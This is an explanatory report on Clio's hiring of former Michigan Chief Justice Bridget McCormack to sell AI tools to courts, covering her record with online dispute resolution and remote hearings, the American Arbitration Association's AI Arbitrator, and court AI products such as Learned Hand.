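# Clio's hiring of former Michigan Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack to lead its courts business

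## What Clio announced in September 2026

Clio is a Canadian company that makes software for running law firms and, more recently, for legal research. In September 2026 it announced that Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, would join it as General Manager, Judiciary. Her job would be to bring in courts and judges as customers for AI tools that Clio had just begun to build.

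When Clio announced the hire, McCormack was president and chief executive of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). *Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2024), a podcast by the law firm Seyfarth, introduced the AAA as a nonprofit that provides arbitration and mediation to people and organisations who want to settle conflicts out of court. In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides reach their own agreement. In arbitration, the parties agree to be bound by the decision, called an award, of someone who is not a court judge.

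### The sequence of announcements

Clio had made its first hire for the courts business a few weeks earlier. On 25 August it named Pablo Arredondo, a cofounder of the legal research company Casetext, as Senior Vice President, Judiciary. Harris-Davison (2026) covered the appointment the same day in *Clio hires legal tech veteran to overhaul backlogged courts*. According to LawNext's *Pablo Arredondo, Casetext Cofounder and Legal AI Pioneer, Joins Clio* (2026), the appointment was Clio's first dedicated move into the judiciary, and Arredondo was to start on 31 August.

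On 9 September the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced that McCormack would step down on 2 October to take a leadership role in advancing the use of AI in courts and judicial chambers. It did not name her new employer, which would make its own announcement. LawNext reported the departure that day and found the timing interesting because Clio had declared its interest in judges two weeks before, but it did not say that Clio was hiring her.

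By 18 September 2026, Law360 had reported that McCormack was joining Clio, in *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*. On 21 September, Legal Futures reprinted the company's release as *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026). McCormack still had about two weeks left at the AAA when the news became public.

She had run the association since February 2023, or for three and a half years by the count in Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*. The AAA's board appointed Steve Errick, its chief development officer and a former board member, as interim president and chief executive from 2 October, and said that it would conduct a formal search for a permanent one. Errick came to the staff in 2023. His job then, as LawNext's *Former Fastcase, LexisNexis Executive Steve Errick Joins American Arbitration Association* (2023) described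 it, included projects on what AI would do to dispute resolution, and the alliances and acquisitions that might follow. He had earlier been chief operating officer of Fastcase, a legal research company. (The field is a small one: the court-records service that Fastcase once owned now belongs to Clio.)

The chair of the AAA's board, J. Michael Kirkland, said that the strategy McCormack had helped build was the institution's own and would continue without interruption, and that its technology plans had not changed. So Clio has hired someone with experience putting AI into dispute resolution, but the tools she oversaw at the AAA stay there.

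### How Clio divided the work

McCormack leads market and commercial strategy for the judiciary business, and Arredondo leads its product and strategic direction. Roughly, he decides what Clio builds for judges, while she works out which courts might want it and how to persuade them to buy it. Clio had put Arredondo in charge of its whole courts strategy in August, so McCormack took over part of his job. Their roles still overlap, since what a court will buy depends on what the product does. Clio described the two as working alongside each other.

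Her side of the business covers courts, judicial officers and what Clio calls "dispute resolution organizational partners". Besides judges, judicial officers usually include magistrates, commissioners and referees, who decide some matters under a court's authority. The partner group is the least clearly defined. It would include bodies such as the AAA, but "partners" could mean that Clio expects them to buy its software, help develop it or recommend it to others.

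Clio did not name a product, a price, a court that had signed up or a launch date, probably because there was little to name. In its August release, Clio wrote of a judiciary product line that it "will establish", and in a separate statement about its growth it again described the business as still being built. Shortly before he started, Arredondo told LawNext that he would be assembling a team and would work by talking to users, building and iterating.

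Two months later, there was still no sign of a product for judges. Clio's founder and chief executive, Jack Newton, presents new products at ClioCon, the company's large annual conference. Mach (2026), in *Lawyers often slow to adopt new tech because they 'ask hard questions'*, reported on the late October event in Boston and listed a document management system, a business phone system, an AI assistant and the purchase of Page, a service that monitors legislation and regulation across the United States, but mentioned no court product. This is weak evidence about the pace of the work, because most of the conference's audience practises law and Clio had little reason to show them software for judges. Clio can also afford to take its time. In May it said its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had reached $500 million, according to Global Legal Post's *Canadian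 AI legal management platform Clio hires Casetext co-founder*.

### The reasons that McCormack and Newton gave

Public information about the motives for the hire comes from press releases, issued by people who had an interest in presenting it well. Legal Futures printed the September announcement under Clio's byline.

Newton called the judiciary one of the largest opportunities to strengthen the way the legal system works. He said McCormack had led courts and knew how to earn the confidence of the institutions Clio wanted to serve. According to the release, courts adopt technology only from suppliers who understand how courts operate and how judges reach decisions, and who can meet the standards that institutional trust requires. This is a fairly candid account of why a software company would want a former chief justice in charge of its sales to courts. Judges have reason to be wary of a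 vendor and may be less wary of a former judge, though hiring one is not evidence of how good the software will be.

Explaining her move in the AAA's announcement, McCormack said that the new post brought together access to justice, institutional innovation and technology, and that she could not turn down the chance to build something specifically for judges. In Clio's announcement, she said that courts had been under structural pressure for years and that technology now offered a chance to rethink how they are supported. She added that millions of people depend on courts when the stakes are highest, often "without meaningful legal support".

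These last two arguments concern different people. A judge with too many cases would get direct help from a tool that reads filings. A self-represented (or "pro se") litigant, someone who goes to court without a lawyer, would benefit only indirectly, if the judge reached the case sooner or noticed a good point that the litigant had put badly. That could be a real benefit, but it might not appear if, for instance, a court used the time it saved to get through more cases with fewer staff. Nobody could try the product yet in September 2026, so the claim was still only a hope.

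### Chambers, and who pays for court software

The "support" is mostly reading and writing. A judge's own office, called chambers, includes law clerks and staff attorneys who research and draft for the judge. When one side in a lawsuit asks the judge to throw out the case, that request, the other side's answer and every later paper go onto the docket, the official running record of the case's filings and orders. Before the hearing, a clerk may read it all and write a bench memo summarising the facts, the arguments and the law for the judge. Some courts also give the parties a tentative ruling, a draft decision that they can argue against at the hearing and that the judge may change afterwards.

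Many judges have much less help than this suggests. Arredondo, who knew the federal courts from his years as a patent litigator, told LawNext that he had since spoken with judges who shared a clerk or had none. He also expected needs to differ between an appeals court, a trial court and a magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence. Judges with the fewest staff may gain the most from software that can produce a passable bench memo, but they also have the least time and the fewest colleagues to check it.

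The judge who would use such a tool is often not the person who buys it. Congress funds the federal courts, and a central agency, the Administrative Office of the US Courts, supplies their national filing and docket system, partly with the fees people pay to read court records online. State courts get their money from legislatures, counties and filing fees, in proportions that vary by state. A statewide administrator, a county or a single trial court may decide whether to buy software.

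Some states write much of their own court software. Wisconsin Court System's *Richmond named as court system's next CIO, Duggan to serve as deputy* describes an in-house technology group, CCAP, whose systems include the website for looking up circuit court cases, a dashboard for judges and a common web platform for circuit court applications. The new deputy head had more than 25 years of experience with the group. In such a state, Clio would have to persuade officials who already have their own developers, and its product would have to work with systems those developers control. McCormack's job is therefore more like selling to dozens of governments, each with its own budget and habits, than to one large customer.

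### How a court differs from an arbitration body

McCormack's most recent experience is in arbitration, and only some of it will carry over to Clio's courts business. A court can summon an unwilling defendant, its judges hold public office, most of its files are open to the public, and a losing party can usually appeal. An arbitrator has power over a dispute only because the parties agreed to it by contract, often years before the dispute arose. The parties pay the arbitrator, the proceedings are usually private, and a court will set aside the award only on narrow grounds.

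Online dispute resolution falls somewhere between the two. It is a web service where parties can negotiate or mediate a case without going to a courthouse, and a court can run one itself. McCormack launched a statewide platform of this kind when she was chief justice.

How an institution can use AI depends heavily on consent. Two companies in arbitration can agree to let an AI system prepare the decision, and either can refuse, but a tenant facing eviction has no say over the software in the judge's chambers. When Clio set out in August what technology for the judiciary must do, it put protecting judicial independence and impartiality first, ahead of transparency and security. This is complicated for Clio because its existing customers include lawyers who argue before the judges it now hopes to serve.

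### What a language model can do with a case file

The products Clio has in mind would use large language models, AI systems that learn from text and can summarise, answer questions and draft. These models read text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Arredondo told LawNext that something like three billion tokens, or more than two billion words, would reach court dockets on a single Monday. It was a rough figure, given in conversation, but even a tenth of it would be far more than judges and their clerks could read closely in a day.

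A model given one case file can put the filings in order, identify each side's claims, match the arguments in one brief with the replies in the other, and point to the pages of the record each side relies on. It can then draft a bench memo or a tentative ruling. The AAA's AI arbitrator does something similar. McKinsey, which developed it with the AAA, says it can review filings and supporting documents, break claims into their component arguments and generate a draft award.

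A human arbitrator oversees each step. McKinsey calls this "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review and approve the AI's output before it takes effect. As a partner in the project, McKinsey has a reason to stress this safeguard. How much it protects anyone depends on what the reviewer does.

Part of the reviewer's work is to catch hallucinations, which are false statements or invented citations stated as fact in a model's output. A made-up case can look exactly like a real one, so the reviewer has to check that each cited case exists. This is tedious, but a clerk with access to a legal database can do it.

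Anchoring, the influence of a first answer on the judgment of the person reviewing it, is harder to guard against. A judge who reads a fluent draft ruling before the briefs may agree with it partly because it came first, and would find nothing in the draft to mark as an error. A clerk's bench memo can have the same effect, but the judge chose the clerk, knows roughly where the clerk tends to go wrong, and can ask what the memo left out.

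## McCormack's record with technology, 2013 to 2026

McCormack worked in criminal defence before she turned to court technology. She started in New York as a trial lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, then moved to the Office of the Appellate Defender, according to IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. She joined the law faculty at Yale in 1996 and at the University of Michigan in 1998. Her official biography, the American Arbitration Association's *Bridget M. McCormack*, lists ten years as associate dean in charge of Michigan's clinics, where students work on real cases. She also cofounded the Michigan Innocence Clinic, which takes wrongful conviction cases that do not rely on DNA evidence. By April 2024 its work had led to the exoneration of 41 people.

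McCormack joined the Michigan Supreme Court in 2013, and her fellow justices chose her as chief justice in January 2019. Her best-known technology work there dates from her four years as chief. Michigan's supreme court writes the procedural rules for the state's trial courts and oversees those courts through the State Court Administrative Office, so a chief justice with an interest in technology can get a good deal done. But the chief justice has only one of seven votes on the rules, and trial courts depend on local governments for much of their money. During the pandemic, McCormack also co-chaired the technology and rapid response committees of the two national bodies for chief justices and state court administrators. Many of the people Clio now wants to reach belong to those bodies.

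### An online service for small disputes

As chief justice, McCormack launched MI-Resolve, a free statewide platform for online dispute resolution. It handles disputes over matters such as unpaid loans, rental deposits and car repairs. The State Court Administrative Office created it in 2019, tested it at three mediation centres later that year, and extended it to all 83 counties on 1 July 2020, three months ahead of schedule, after the pandemic had shut the courthouses. *Evaluation of Two Statewide Virtual Dispute Resolution Services in Michigan* (Pizzuti and Campbell, 2022) credits Michigan as the first state to offer such a service to every resident. McCormack promoted the platform in local television interviews. In a Michigan Supreme Court release about the first 17 counties, she said that courts had to be open online as well as in person.

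Suppose a tenant wants a deposit back. The tenant opens the local mediation centre's web page, describes the dispute and enters the landlord's email address, and the platform sends the landlord an invitation. If the landlord registers, the two can exchange messages and offers and upload documents such as the lease, without having to be online at the same time. If neither has gone to court, they get seven days to settle the matter alone. The centre then assigns a mediator, a volunteer with at least 40 hours of training, who joins the written conversation. If a court case is already pending, the mediator joins at once.

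When the two sides agree, they electronically sign a form that binds them like any other written contract. If a case is pending, they must also file the agreement with the court before the hearing date. If they don't agree, they can still go to court, where neither can use what the other wrote on the platform, with a few exceptions such as threats. The system uses forms, messages and human mediators rather than AI. By 2022 there was a second, similar system for separated parents who disagree about time with their children, according to the State Court Administrative Office's *Community Dispute Resolution Program Annual Report 2022*.

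Court Innovations spent about a year building MI-Resolve from a platform that courts elsewhere used mostly for traffic tickets and other minor cases. It is hard to tell how many people used MI-Resolve, because the company could not give the evaluators any figures on use or results. The evaluators had to ask the directors of the 17 mediation centres instead. In the summer of 2021, about half reported between zero and ten cases, and the others reported from 50 to more than 300. If nine busier centres had handled 300 cases each, the state's total would have been a little under 3,000 in the first year or so. The 17 centres took in more than 15,000 disputes of all kinds in the first nine months of 2021.

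Some of the obstacles were mundane. A person could not open a case without the other side's email address, which many people did not have. Some made one up to get past the form, and the centre found out days later. Invitations came from a no-reply address that looked like spam, and the other side could ignore them even when the address was right. A version for disputes with several parties, which centres had expected in late 2020, was delayed until December 2021, partly by staff turnover at the vendor. Some local courts had little interest in referring people to the service, and some mediators saw no reason to change a system that worked.

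Pizzuti and Campbell found that courts and others who referred cases to MI-Resolve had mostly favourable opinions of it. The centres' own staff were divided, and those who used it most were the most satisfied. Only 51 people answered the survey, and the centres' directors had picked most of those invited. The evaluators had also wanted to survey the disputants, for whom the service was meant, but the State Court Administrative Office objected on privacy grounds, so the evaluation does not include their views.

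The State Court Administrative Office's *Michigan Community Dispute Resolution Program 2024 Annual Report* still lists MI-Resolve as a service. It reports a total of 15,724 cases across the programme's centres, with a settlement in 63% of those where all parties agreed to take part, but has no separate count for MI-Resolve.

Ordinary video calls, which everyone had to learn to use anyway, spread much faster than the tool designed for the job. All 17 centres began mediating on Zoom during the pandemic. They resolved about 9,300 cases in nine months of 2021, the same number as in nine months of 2019. Their success rate fell from 71% of referred cases to 59%, largely because more people could not be reached or failed to turn up.

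### Hearings on Zoom

The State Court Administrative Office had obtained Zoom licences in May 2019, ten months before it needed them, and some courts were already experimenting with limited online hearings. The courts were otherwise unprepared. The office's *Michigan Trial Courts* (2021), a committee's report on the lessons of the pandemic, found that only 24% of the courts surveyed had a written emergency plan, and none had considered having nearly everyone work from home.

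By April 2021 Michigan's trial courts had held more than 3 million hours of hearings on Zoom. About a year later the total had passed 5 million, according to Bridge Michigan, a news site, and more than 180 trial courts had set up YouTube accounts to stream hearings. These numbers don't measure whether people got better or worse decisions. In July 2021 the supreme court told trial courts to keep using remote technology as much as possible until further notice.

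Three of the seven justices objected. *'Remote' control?*, Kirvan's account of the dispute for the Detroit Legal News group, covers both sides. McCormack argued that people without bus fare or paid leave no longer missed their court dates, that lawyers could appear in several counties in a day, and that the public could watch. Justices David Viviano and Richard Bernstein replied that emergency orders had prevented large in-person proceedings for 18 months and had added to a backlog that more video could not clear. They wanted local chief judges to run their own courtrooms. Justice Brian Zahra accepted that remote hearings could improve access but thought that judges lost authority on a screen and that interim rules tend to become permanent.

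Kirsten Hartig, a district judge in Oakland County, told the justices that lawyers had appeared at remote hearings while driving or jogging, and that participants had slept, smoked marijuana or used the toilet on camera. Jessica Zimbelman of the State Appellate Defender Office argued that if remote hearings were the norm, people accused of crimes would feel pressure to give up their right to be in the room. Legal aid lawyers were more favorable. Ashley Lowe, who runs Lakeshore Legal Aid, said that her lawyers now helped an average of 140 clients each, up from 100 in 2018, and that far fewer tenants lost eviction cases by failing to appear. Tenants were also getting emergency rent money at the time, so the drop in those losses can't be attributed entirely to Zoom.

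The committee on lessons from the pandemic reviewed 128 responses, mostly from courts, and found little support for a rule that presumed remote hearings, but it still recommended one for certain civil matters. In August 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court adopted a version of it in *ADM File No. 2020-08* (2022). Video became the default for civil scheduling conferences, routine pretrial hearings and disputes over the exchange of evidence. Trials and hearings with witnesses stayed in person unless the judge decided otherwise, and in civil cases the judge had to hear from the parties first. In criminal cases the rule favoured video for a few steps, such as arraignments and pleas in the circuit courts, and presumed an in-person hearing for the rest.

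Anyone in a civil case could still ask to appear in person, and the judge then had to be there too. A judge could also move a hearing from video to the courtroom but had to give reasons in writing or on the record. Thomas Boyd, then the state court administrator, explained to judges in *New Rules Regarding Remote Proceedings* (2022) that this record would allow an appeals court to review the choice. He said that more than 2,000 people had contributed views.

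The argument was still unsettled when McCormack left the court at the end of that year. Law360's *Mich. Supreme Court Mulls Remote Court Access Rules* (2026) describes a May 2026 hearing on a proposal to require judges to stay within 30 miles of the courthouse when they preside by video. One district judge called the limit arbitrary.

### The eviction programme

The third Michigan project used technology mainly to deliver rent assistance and legal help in eviction cases. Before the pandemic, landlords in the state filed about one eviction case a year for every six rented homes. Lawyers represented 83% of the landlords and fewer than 5% of the tenants. Since 2010, a city programme in Kalamazoo had tried to settle such cases by bringing legal aid and rent assistance into the courthouse. Michigan expanded this approach statewide in July 2020.

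Federal pandemic relief paid for the program. Tjapkes and Lowe's *COVID-19 eviction crisis* puts the budget at $60 million, with $50 million for rent and the rest for caseworkers, lawyers and administration. A participating landlord could receive up to 90% of the unpaid rent in one payment, according to the radio station WMMQ. In return, the landlord had to forgive late fees and up to 10% of the debt, and let the tenant stay. The supreme court issued an order that moved the hearings online, postponed cases automatically so that tenants could seek help, and required courts to tell tenants about legal help and rental assistance.

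Zoom made the volume manageable. Legal aid staff and housing agencies could attend eviction hearings without travelling from court to court, and some mediation centres split a call into private breakout rooms to run up to 25 cases at once.

Benton, Dewar and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Michigan Evictions*, found that between July and December 2020 the programme's legal aid staff gave some help in 15,234 cases, or 32% of all eviction cases filed. Where they gave extensive help, 97% of the tenants avoided eviction. That figure excludes tenants who got less help. Federal restrictions also protected many tenants from eviction during this period, and landlords had a generous offer available, so the figure cannot show what the online hearings achieved by themselves. *Eviction Diversion Program*, a summary of the legal aid grants for 2022, reports 33,029 completed cases and 7,667 households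 for whom the lawyers prevented an eviction.

McCormack shares the credit with the governor's office, the state housing authority, legal aid groups and local charities. Still, getting all of them and dozens of trial courts to follow one procedure within a few months was difficult, and it is probably the part of her Michigan record closest to what Clio needs.

### The AI Arbitrator

McCormack was in her third year at the American Arbitration Association (AAA) when it opened its AI Arbitrator to the public. *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the release on 3 November. (ICDR is the association's international division.) Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) called it the first AI tool that a major arbitration body had used to generate awards.

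*All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), a feature for The Verge, links the project to McCormack's time as chief justice, when she reviewed complaints that lower-court judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. The connection is that a machine could at least go through every issue each time.

The tool takes only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on paper, without witnesses or a hearing. A plasterer might claim $15,000 in unpaid invoices, and the builder might answer that the work was late and full of cracks. In the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, a podcast recorded at an AI conference, McCormack said the association had wanted to start with a closed universe, meaning cases in which everything that matters should be in the file.

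The plasterer and the builder must both agree to the process, or the case goes to an ordinary arbitration. Each then submits a statement of its position with the evidence and the law it relies on. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. The AI then writes a fuller account of the dispute, with a timeline, the two positions and the main issues, to which the parties can add comments for the arbitrator to read.

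From here on, the AI and the arbitrator work without the plasterer and the builder, who never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the AI first writes up the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the write-up. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback. Finally, the AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises, signs and issues.

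The association built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, according to the law firm Akin Gump's article *International Arbitration* (2026). Feiner reports that it runs on OpenAI's models. Several AI agents divide the work of sorting the parties' arguments, the issues, the evidence and the law. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 of the association's construction awards, refined it with expert-labelled examples, and had construction lawyers and arbitrators test it.

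Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, arbitration lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), gave a slightly different figure of about 1,400 cases, all of which arbitrators had decided on documents alone. They pointed out that few other kinds of dispute have such a tidy collection of past decisions, which could make it hard to extend the tool. The association had said it would move into other industries and larger claims in 2026. On its web page, which lists awards the product won in 2026, the association still advertises it for two-party construction cases. The association has also added a simulator that shows a company how an arbitrator might see its case before it files.

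### The advertised savings

The AAA advertises that its AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45% and time by 20 to 25%. At those rates, a hypothetical dispute that would cost $20,000 and take 60 days in an ordinary documents-only arbitration would cost $11,000 to $13,000 and take 45 to 48 days.

These figures come from the association and have varied. In February 2026, Akin Gump reported a projection that cases that normally take 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a cut of 40 to 50%. Other lawyers have cited the association's estimates of savings of 30 to 50% in cost and 25 to 30% in time.

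The source of the numbers is also unclear. In December 2025 Bates and Torres-Fowler wrote that the association expected savings of around 20 to 25% in time and 35% or more in cost, figures they took from a document the association had issued before the launch. The product page now presents the same numbers as early results. The forecast may have been very accurate, but more likely the figures come from trials before the launch, since Akin Gump attributes them to trialling, and have not changed since.

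Nobody outside the association seems to know how many cases the AI Arbitrator has decided. There is no count on the product page or in the articles that lawyers and academics wrote about the tool between November 2025 and May 2026. The number may well be small, since Bates and Torres-Fowler described the service as still in a beta test with fewer than ten arbitrators, and nine are named on the product page. Akin Gump promised to return to the subject once there was more reliable data on the quality of the awards.

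### Objections to the AI Arbitrator, and the replies

An arbitration award is only useful if a court will enforce it. When the loser's assets are abroad, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign awards. Akin Gump identifies two arguments a loser might try, that the award was not really made by arbitrators, as the treaty requires, and that the use of AI offends the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report, 2026) collects the views of a dozen practitioners, two of whom, Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, say that France and the United Arab Emirates require a human arbitrator.

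The association replies that both parties opted in and that a person decides. Andrew Barton, the vice president in charge of the tool, told Akin Gump that the arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and the signed award. That is a good answer if the arbitrator has really considered the case. When a losing party challenges an award, Bates and Torres-Fowler expect judges to ask whether the arbitrator did so and whether the process was fair and open.

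On fairness, the association says that the system is not a black box, because the parties check its summaries. This is a real safeguard, since it lets them correct misunderstandings before the decision. But they can check only the AI's account of their arguments, not how it weighs the evidence. If it weighs the photographs of the cracks wrongly, the plasterer will not find out before the award arrives, and may not find out then. Parties in an ordinary arbitration do not usually see a draft either, but there the reasoning starts with the arbitrator who signs the award. Three lawyers at Winston & Strawn told Mealey's International Arbitration Report that keeping the draft secret might be acceptable in simple disputes, but that in complex ones the parties may need to see it, or at least learn how far the arbitrator relied on it.

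A related worry is that the system could learn biases from the past awards in its training data. Another lawyer on the panel, Daniel Guadalupe, wondered whether it might learn to favour homeowners over contractors. The AAA says that it has looked for biases and corrected them, and that a governance committee oversees the tool. However, *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) notes that arbitration awards are often confidential. Outsiders would therefore struggle to repeat the AAA's check for bias.

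Most of these replies depend on the arbitrator, who may simply go along with the draft. Gorer cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and fears that arbitrators will become reviewers of someone else's reasoning. Researchers have also run experiments on anchoring, a related bias. Richman and Sabbath argue that an arbitrator who trusts the analysis without going through the evidence will miss mistakes, while one who goes through all of it may not save much time or money.

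The association says an experienced arbitrator checks every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. It has not said how often arbitrators change the result the AI proposes. If they almost never do, either the drafts are excellent or the review is weak, and someone would have to look at the cases to find out which.

On 1 September 2026 the American Arbitration Association published an episode of McCormack's podcast, *How Judges Can Use AI Without Losing Human Judgment*, featuring Jerod Tufte, a justice of the North Dakota Supreme Court. Tufte has built tools on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that write bench memos and check every citation. But he does not let the model recommend how to decide an appeal, and he requires everyone in his chambers, himself included, to form a view of the case before comparing it with the model's output. The AI Arbitrator's published steps do not include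 forming a view first, and the arbitrator gets the AI's analysis before making a decision.

### Her case for AI in courts

McCormack made her argument most fully in April 2026, while she still ran the AAA. *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (McCormack, 2026) was her reply in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, to Arthur Gilbert, a retired appeals court justice. Gilbert had asked ChatGPT to write two paragraphs in his style. He thought they were not bad, and was horrified.

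Her central point is that judges already sign what other people draft. Clerks and staff attorneys have written bench memos and tentative rulings for more than a century, judges revise and sign them, and nobody calls this giving up judicial power. She argues that any objection to a judge starting from someone else's draft applies to clerks as well, and that objecting only because the drafter is a machine is a matter of taste, of no interest to people waiting for a decision.

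This argument works well against Gilbert, who had objected to AI drafting as such, but less well as a general defence of AI in chambers. A clerk works for one judge or one court and eventually leaves, so a clerk's blind spots affect a limited number of cases. If a thousand judges use the same software, a weakness in reading handwritten complaints from prisoners, for example, will affect a thousand courtrooms, and each judge will see only a few examples of it. But testing the software on old cases could reveal the weakness, and no court would test a clerk that way.

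She then discusses what happens without AI. She cites a Gallup poll that found a record low of 35% of Americans had confidence in the judicial system, and figures on judges' health, including that 30% of judicial officers meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. She describes a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months, and a prisoner who has waited two years because nobody has had time to read his request. She wants AI compared with the courts as they are, not with a judge who has good clerks and plenty of time.

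That seems the right comparison, and critics of AI in courts often skip it. The poll is weaker support. McCormack stresses that confidence has fallen both among people who approve of the country's leaders and among those who do not, which suggests that the cause is not simply partisan. But this does not show that slowness is the cause. People may distrust courts because of particular rulings, costs, or how judges get their jobs, and deciding motions faster would change none of that.

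McCormack also denies that AI will put judges out of work. She invokes the Jevons paradox, which holds that when people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they may end up using more of it. More efficient steam engines raised the demand for coal, and in her view faster courts will raise the demand for judges. She may be right, but in the same passage she promises that faster courts will clear their backlogs. If speed brings in enough new cases, the backlogs might not shrink.

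Something like this may have started already. On the podcast, Tufte said that self-represented litigants now use AI to get past procedural hurdles that used to stop them, so his court has to decide more cases on their merits. McCormack had heard the same from friends on other state supreme courts, and said lawyers were also filing more papers in each case because it had become easier. By this account, judges need AI partly to handle the extra work created by other people's use of it. McCormack saw the opportunity in AI that explains the law to people who cannot afford a lawyer. She said some of them would drop a case once they understood why they would lose it, and would still trust the courts.

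In interviews about the AI Arbitrator, she put more weight on the failings of people. The Verge's podcast interview with her, *The surprising case for AI judges*, opens with a warning that she will say several times that people are unreliable. Feiner describes the rest of the argument, which is that the AI Arbitrator would make mistakes as judges do, but would always show its work, check that each side agreed it had understood the facts, and rule on every issue. Overworked judges do skip issues, but a language model's written explanation may not show how it reached its result, and a tidy list of reasons can make a wrong result look more careful than it is.

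McCormack had a stake in the argument, first because she led an organisation that sold an AI decision tool, and then because she joined a company that wants to sell one to judges. She was interested in access to courts long before she took either job.

### What a public court could use

Parts of the AI Arbitrator would transfer easily to courts. Judges decide many motions on documents alone, including the kind McCormack's single mother was waiting on. A court could begin with one narrow type of motion, as the AAA began with one type of dispute. It could also show both sides a neutral summary of their arguments before the judge relied on it. Litigants normally can't correct a clerk's bench memo, so this might make an AI memo fairer than a human one.

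Having the parties approve a legal summary would work best when both sides have lawyers. The parties in the AAA's construction cases are mostly businesses, but a tenant who has trouble reading a summary may approve one that leaves out the best defence. The tenant would then be worse off than before, because the court could cite the approval.

The AAA's answers to its critics rely heavily on the parties' consent, and a public court cannot rely on that. A court also cannot choose its users, as the AAA did when it put nine arbitrators on its panel. Any state court system that adopts such a tool will have some judges who distrust it and others who trust it too much. McCormack dealt with distrustful judges over the use of Zoom, and she learned from MI-Resolve that the support of the state's highest court does not make local courts use a new service. She gained her experience with AI at the AAA,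 because the Michigan Supreme Court did not start using an AI tool until 2025, after she had left.

The remote-hearing rules of 2022 may be the most useful precedent she brings. They made a technology that many litigants had not chosen the default for routine matters, but kept it out of most trials, let participants ask to appear in person, and required judges to explain any departure from the default. A court could write similar rules for AI in chambers. It would first have to tell the parties that the judge was using AI, because anyone can see that a hearing is on Zoom, but a litigant cannot tell from a ruling whether AI wrote the first draft.

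## How courts began to buy AI for judges, 2025 to mid-2026

The AI tool that the Michigan Supreme Court took up in 2025 came from Learned Hand, a startup that sells only to courts. By the time Clio hired Arredondo and McCormack, Learned Hand was also running a pilot in the largest trial court in the United States, and other judges were using the AI features in their ordinary legal research services. Clio was entering an existing but young market. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (2025) reports that in a national survey of courts released that July, only 17% of respondents said their courts used generative AI. It adds that court leaders were hesitant even though many felt overwhelmed by their caseloads.

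Shlomo Klapper founded Learned Hand, which shares its name with a well-known American appeals judge, in 2024. Before that, according to Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*, he clerked for a federal appeals judge, litigated commercial disputes at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and worked as a deployment strategist at Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir's customers include governments, so he had some preparation for buyers who move slowly.

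### How Learned Hand's tool works

If a shopkeeper sues an insurer over storm damage, the insurer may file a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. A research attorney at the court uploads the motion, the shopkeeper's response and the exhibits to Learned Hand, which has a separate workflow for each major type of motion. The software then organises the record, researches the law, analyses the arguments and drafts a document. Ambrogi, who hosts the LawNext podcast, lists bench memos and orders among the results. The software can also imitate a judge's style from samples of earlier writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), a radio station's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting.

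Learned Hand runs the tool on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A court that buys it therefore also depends on those three suppliers, whose models change often. If Learned Hand replaces a model, the court's earlier test results may no longer apply to the software its judges use.

Learned Hand mainly adds control over sources. When Learned Hand (2025) announced its Michigan contract, Klapper described the platform as "a closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and guidance from the court. McCormack used the same phrase about the AI Arbitrator's cases, but she was referring to the evidence rather than the law. An ordinary chatbot may cite a nonexistent case because the citation resembles others in its training text. Restricting the tool to a vetted collection should make invented cases much rarer, though a model can still misread a real one.

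A feature called Deep Verify is meant to catch those misreadings by checking every sentence of a draft order against its cited source. If the draft states that the shopkeeper's policy excludes flood damage and cites page 12, the software compares the sentence with page 12 and gives the attorney a link to the page. Judge Lawrence Riff, who supervises the civil division in Los Angeles, said on a Daily Journal podcast that it also flags case law that a lawyer has made up or overstated. That could be useful even to a judge who never uses the software for drafting.

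The check misses omissions because it only covers sentences that are in the draft. If the shopkeeper swore that a burst pipe caused the damage and the draft leaves this out, every remaining sentence could still pass. A language model doing the checking might also misread the same things as the model that wrote the draft. The attorney still has to know the file well enough to notice what is missing, which takes much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

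Some advertised features go beyond what most judges ask of a clerk. Learned Hand's sales page, *Join us in Empowering the Judiciary*, advertises new ways to frame an argument, settlement ideas and simulations of each party's perspective. Reframing an argument could help a self-represented litigant, but it could also lead a judge to supply one side with an argument it never made, and the other side would reasonably object.

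### Michigan's contract

Learned Hand announced its contract with the Michigan Supreme Court on 11 August 2025. The court had first run a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases. This is a sensible first test because it puts no live case at risk. It works less well where the two disagree, because the court's earlier memo may not be the better one and someone has to go back to the file to find out which was right.

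The announcement gives no price, number of cases or results. It states only that the comparison was meant to ensure accuracy, transparency and fidelity to the law. The court was apparently satisfied enough to sign, which is some evidence that the tool was useful to its staff, but other courts cannot tell from the announcement how often the tool made mistakes.

McCormack left the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022, but its contract with a competitor of Clio affects her new job. She is best known at that court and might have expected her warmest reception there.

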